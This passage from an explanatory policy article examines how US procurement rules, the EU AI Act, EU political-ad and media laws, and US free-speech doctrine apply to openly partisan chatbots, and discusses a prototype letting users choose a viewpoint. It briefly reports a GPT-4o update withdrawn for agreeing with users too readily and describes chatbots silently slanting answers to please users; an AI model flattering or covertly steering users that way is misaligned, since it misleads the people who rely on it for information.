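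Topic scores also help predict how a chatbot will affect its users' opinions. In an experiment with 1,500 people, researchers chose chatbots with a strong lean on the topic under discussion, because a model's overall lean could have been in the opposite direction. People who consulted one were about five percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the chatbot. About two-thirds of their messages only asked for information.

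### Which rules reach a partisan chatbot?

The table covers four sets of rules that require some form of disclosure about AI or political media.

| Rules | What they require | Do they cover an openly partisan chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal purchasing rules | Sellers give agencies documents about a model | Only if a federal agency buys it |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbot providers tell users that they are dealing with an AI | Yes, but not its lean |
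| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Political advertisements name their sponsors | Probably only advertisements that appear in it |
| European Media Freedom Act | Media companies name their owners | Probably not, unless a media company runs it |

### American purchasing rules

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must answer factual questions truthfully, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The order also says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market.

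The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued guidance that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to write both principles into new contracts for language models. Agencies must ask every seller for its rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for more detailed information, including:

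- system prompts, particularly on how to answer when the evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation
- the results of bias tests and the methods behind them
- any changes a reseller has made through prompts, fine-tuning or filters
- any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules.

These documents would give a user much of the information listed in the six items. But sellers give them to an agency, and the guidance doesn't require agencies to publish them. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, also criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate their own models.

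It is unclear whether an agency could buy an openly partisan chatbot. The exception suggests it could, because users can easily see a declared viewpoint, and the order lets sellers be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt. But the same principle first requires tools to be nonpartisan, which could be read more strictly to mean that a model must stay neutral until a user asks it to take a side.

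By October 2026, parts of the government were applying the order in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, had dropped the ban on partisan judgments from its contract clause. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause keeps much of the order's wording on truthfulness but asks sellers only for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Sellers must also report, within seven days, any significant change that makes a model more biased, which is the closest these rules come to a dated record of changes.

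The GSA clause took effect on October 19, and formal rulemaking is due to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. One day later, the Pentagon told military buyers in a memo that complying with the order and OMB's guidance was mandatory. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the memo came with template contract language. OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

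### European disclosure rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The article requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The consolidated text in the Commission's *Article 50*, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments, keeps this duty.

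An openly partisan chatbot has the same duty as any other to disclose that it is an AI, though this duty may require very little. According to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act*, no notice is needed if the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, almost everyone recognised the chatbot as an AI without a label.

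According to the European Commission, another part of Article 50 requires those who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest to label it, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control. This could apply to a chatbot that posts political replies in public, as Arya does on X, but the label would not mention the chatbot's politics.

The AI Act treats systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings further duties, such as assessing and documenting their risks. A chatbot built for an election campaign could fall into this category. The owner of a socialist chatbot might argue that theirs doesn't, because it exists to inform people from a socialist viewpoint.

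Regulation 2024/900 comes closer to intent disclosure. It requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to target an advertisement, recipients must also be told the main reasons they received it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think this would be a better model for persuasive AI than the AI Act's identity disclosure, but note that the regulation doesn't govern chatbots. It might still apply if a party paid for a message to appear beside a chatbot's answers.

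The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires media companies to publish their owners' names and how much state advertising money they receive. It covers companies with editorial responsibility for programmes or press publications, meaning they control the content. A chatbot's owner doesn't select each reply, so a technology company's chatbot probably falls outside the Act. A newspaper that launches its own chatbot must still name its owners, because the Act already covers it as a newspaper.

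Under the Act, media companies that want protection against having their posts removed by very large online platforms must declare that they don't publish AI-generated text without human review or editorial control.

### Could American law require more?

The US Constitution limits the government's power to make people say things, even true things. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised in newspapers that women injured by a contraceptive device would owe no legal fees if they lost, without saying that they might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that warning. A state may make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't too burdensome.

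In *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the case about California's pregnancy centres, the Court refused to apply this lenient standard to the notice for licensed centres because it described services offered by the state rather than by the centres, and because abortion was a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to say that they had no medical licence. The Court found this rule too burdensome, even though the notice stated a plain fact about the centres themselves. For example, a billboard with the words "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

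A law requiring chatbot owners to disclose their names would have the best chance of surviving in court. Congress set a precedent with the press in 1912, when it required newspapers that used cheap second-class postage to publish their owners' names and mark paid articles as advertisements. The Supreme Court upheld the law the next year, but it treated these duties as conditions of a postal subsidy, which chatbots don't receive.

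A rule requiring owners to disclose a chatbot's measured lean would probably face much stronger objections. An owner could argue that a left-right score is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and the disagreement between tests of Arya would support this. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the Constitution by making social networks report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A rule forcing owners to publish a chatbot's instructions about politics could fail for similar reasons, since it resembles making a newspaper publish its editor's memos.

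These limits protect openly partisan owners most, because the case for treating their chatbots as speech is strongest. An owner who advertises a chatbot as neutral is also making a claim about a product, and American law doesn't protect deceptive advertising. But a regulator would have to prove the claim false, which would require an accepted definition of neutrality.

### Would it be better to let users choose?

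Users wouldn't need to be told a chatbot's viewpoint if they had picked it themselves. Andrew Hall's essay for Free Systems describes a prototype that works this way. It first answers a political question using neutrality instructions that Hall based on those for Claude, Grok and OpenAI's models. The user can then pick a viewpoint from a menu, such as libertarian or MAGA, and get another answer. The same Google model writes every answer. Hall created the viewpoints by changing its prompt, with help from Claude, which also suggested reading for each one.

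He sketches three ways to build such a choice into a popular chatbot:

- The chatbot gives its usual answer and then offers a further analysis from a named viewpoint. This interrupts users least, but it achieves little if they seldom accept.
- The chatbot shows answers from different viewpoints side by side. Users see opposing arguments without having to ask, but they have more to read, and somebody must decide which viewpoints to show.
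- Users choose a viewpoint from a marketplace before asking anything. This is the most explicit choice, but most conversations aren't political, and users may forget what they chose or never hear another side.

Side-by-side answers have an advantage over any notice because, if a socialist and a conservative version both summarise the day's news, a user can see which stories each one left out. But Hall has built a demonstration and has not run an experiment. He lists, as a question for companies to study, whether such choices leave people better informed.

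His designs are an alternative to chatbots that silently guess what a user wants to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it agreed with users too readily. The federal purchasing rules don't clearly prevent such guessing on political topics, because neither the order nor OMB's guidance defines "prompted by". A company could claim that a user's tone or earlier conversations had prompted a slanted answer. A viewpoint chosen from a menu would fit the exception much better.

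Letting users choose a viewpoint reduces the owner's influence, because the owner no longer decides which side each person hears. But the owner still decides which viewpoints to offer. One of Hall's readers asked where the prototype's five viewpoints had come from, and why they didn't include an old-school Republican, a social democrat or a Green. A list with two moderate versions of the left and only an angry version of the right could make the right look unreasonable before anyone asked a question.

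The owner also controls the default answer, which may be the one most people see. And an owner can give every viewpoint the same hidden instruction. If the libertarian, socialist and conservative versions all opposed a tax on data centres, a user who compared them might mistake the owner's commercial interest for rare agreement across the political spectrum.

Hall recognises that a company might caricature a viewpoint it dislikes, and suggests basing each viewpoint on the published texts and speeches of a well-known politician. There is some evidence that a general model can represent both sides acceptably. In a study by Stray and colleagues, conservatives and liberals gave almost equally high ratings to the answers GPT-5.4 wrote for their own side. If outside groups wrote the viewpoints instead, the company would still have to rank them, and those at the top of the list would probably get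 most of the users.

A menu therefore needs its own disclosure of who wrote each viewpoint, what instructions they all share and how the owner decided their order. The same reader suggested letting people describe their politics in their own words, for example as "social progressive but economic conservative". The owner would then no longer choose the list of options, but the owner's model would still determine what such a person hears about rail fares.
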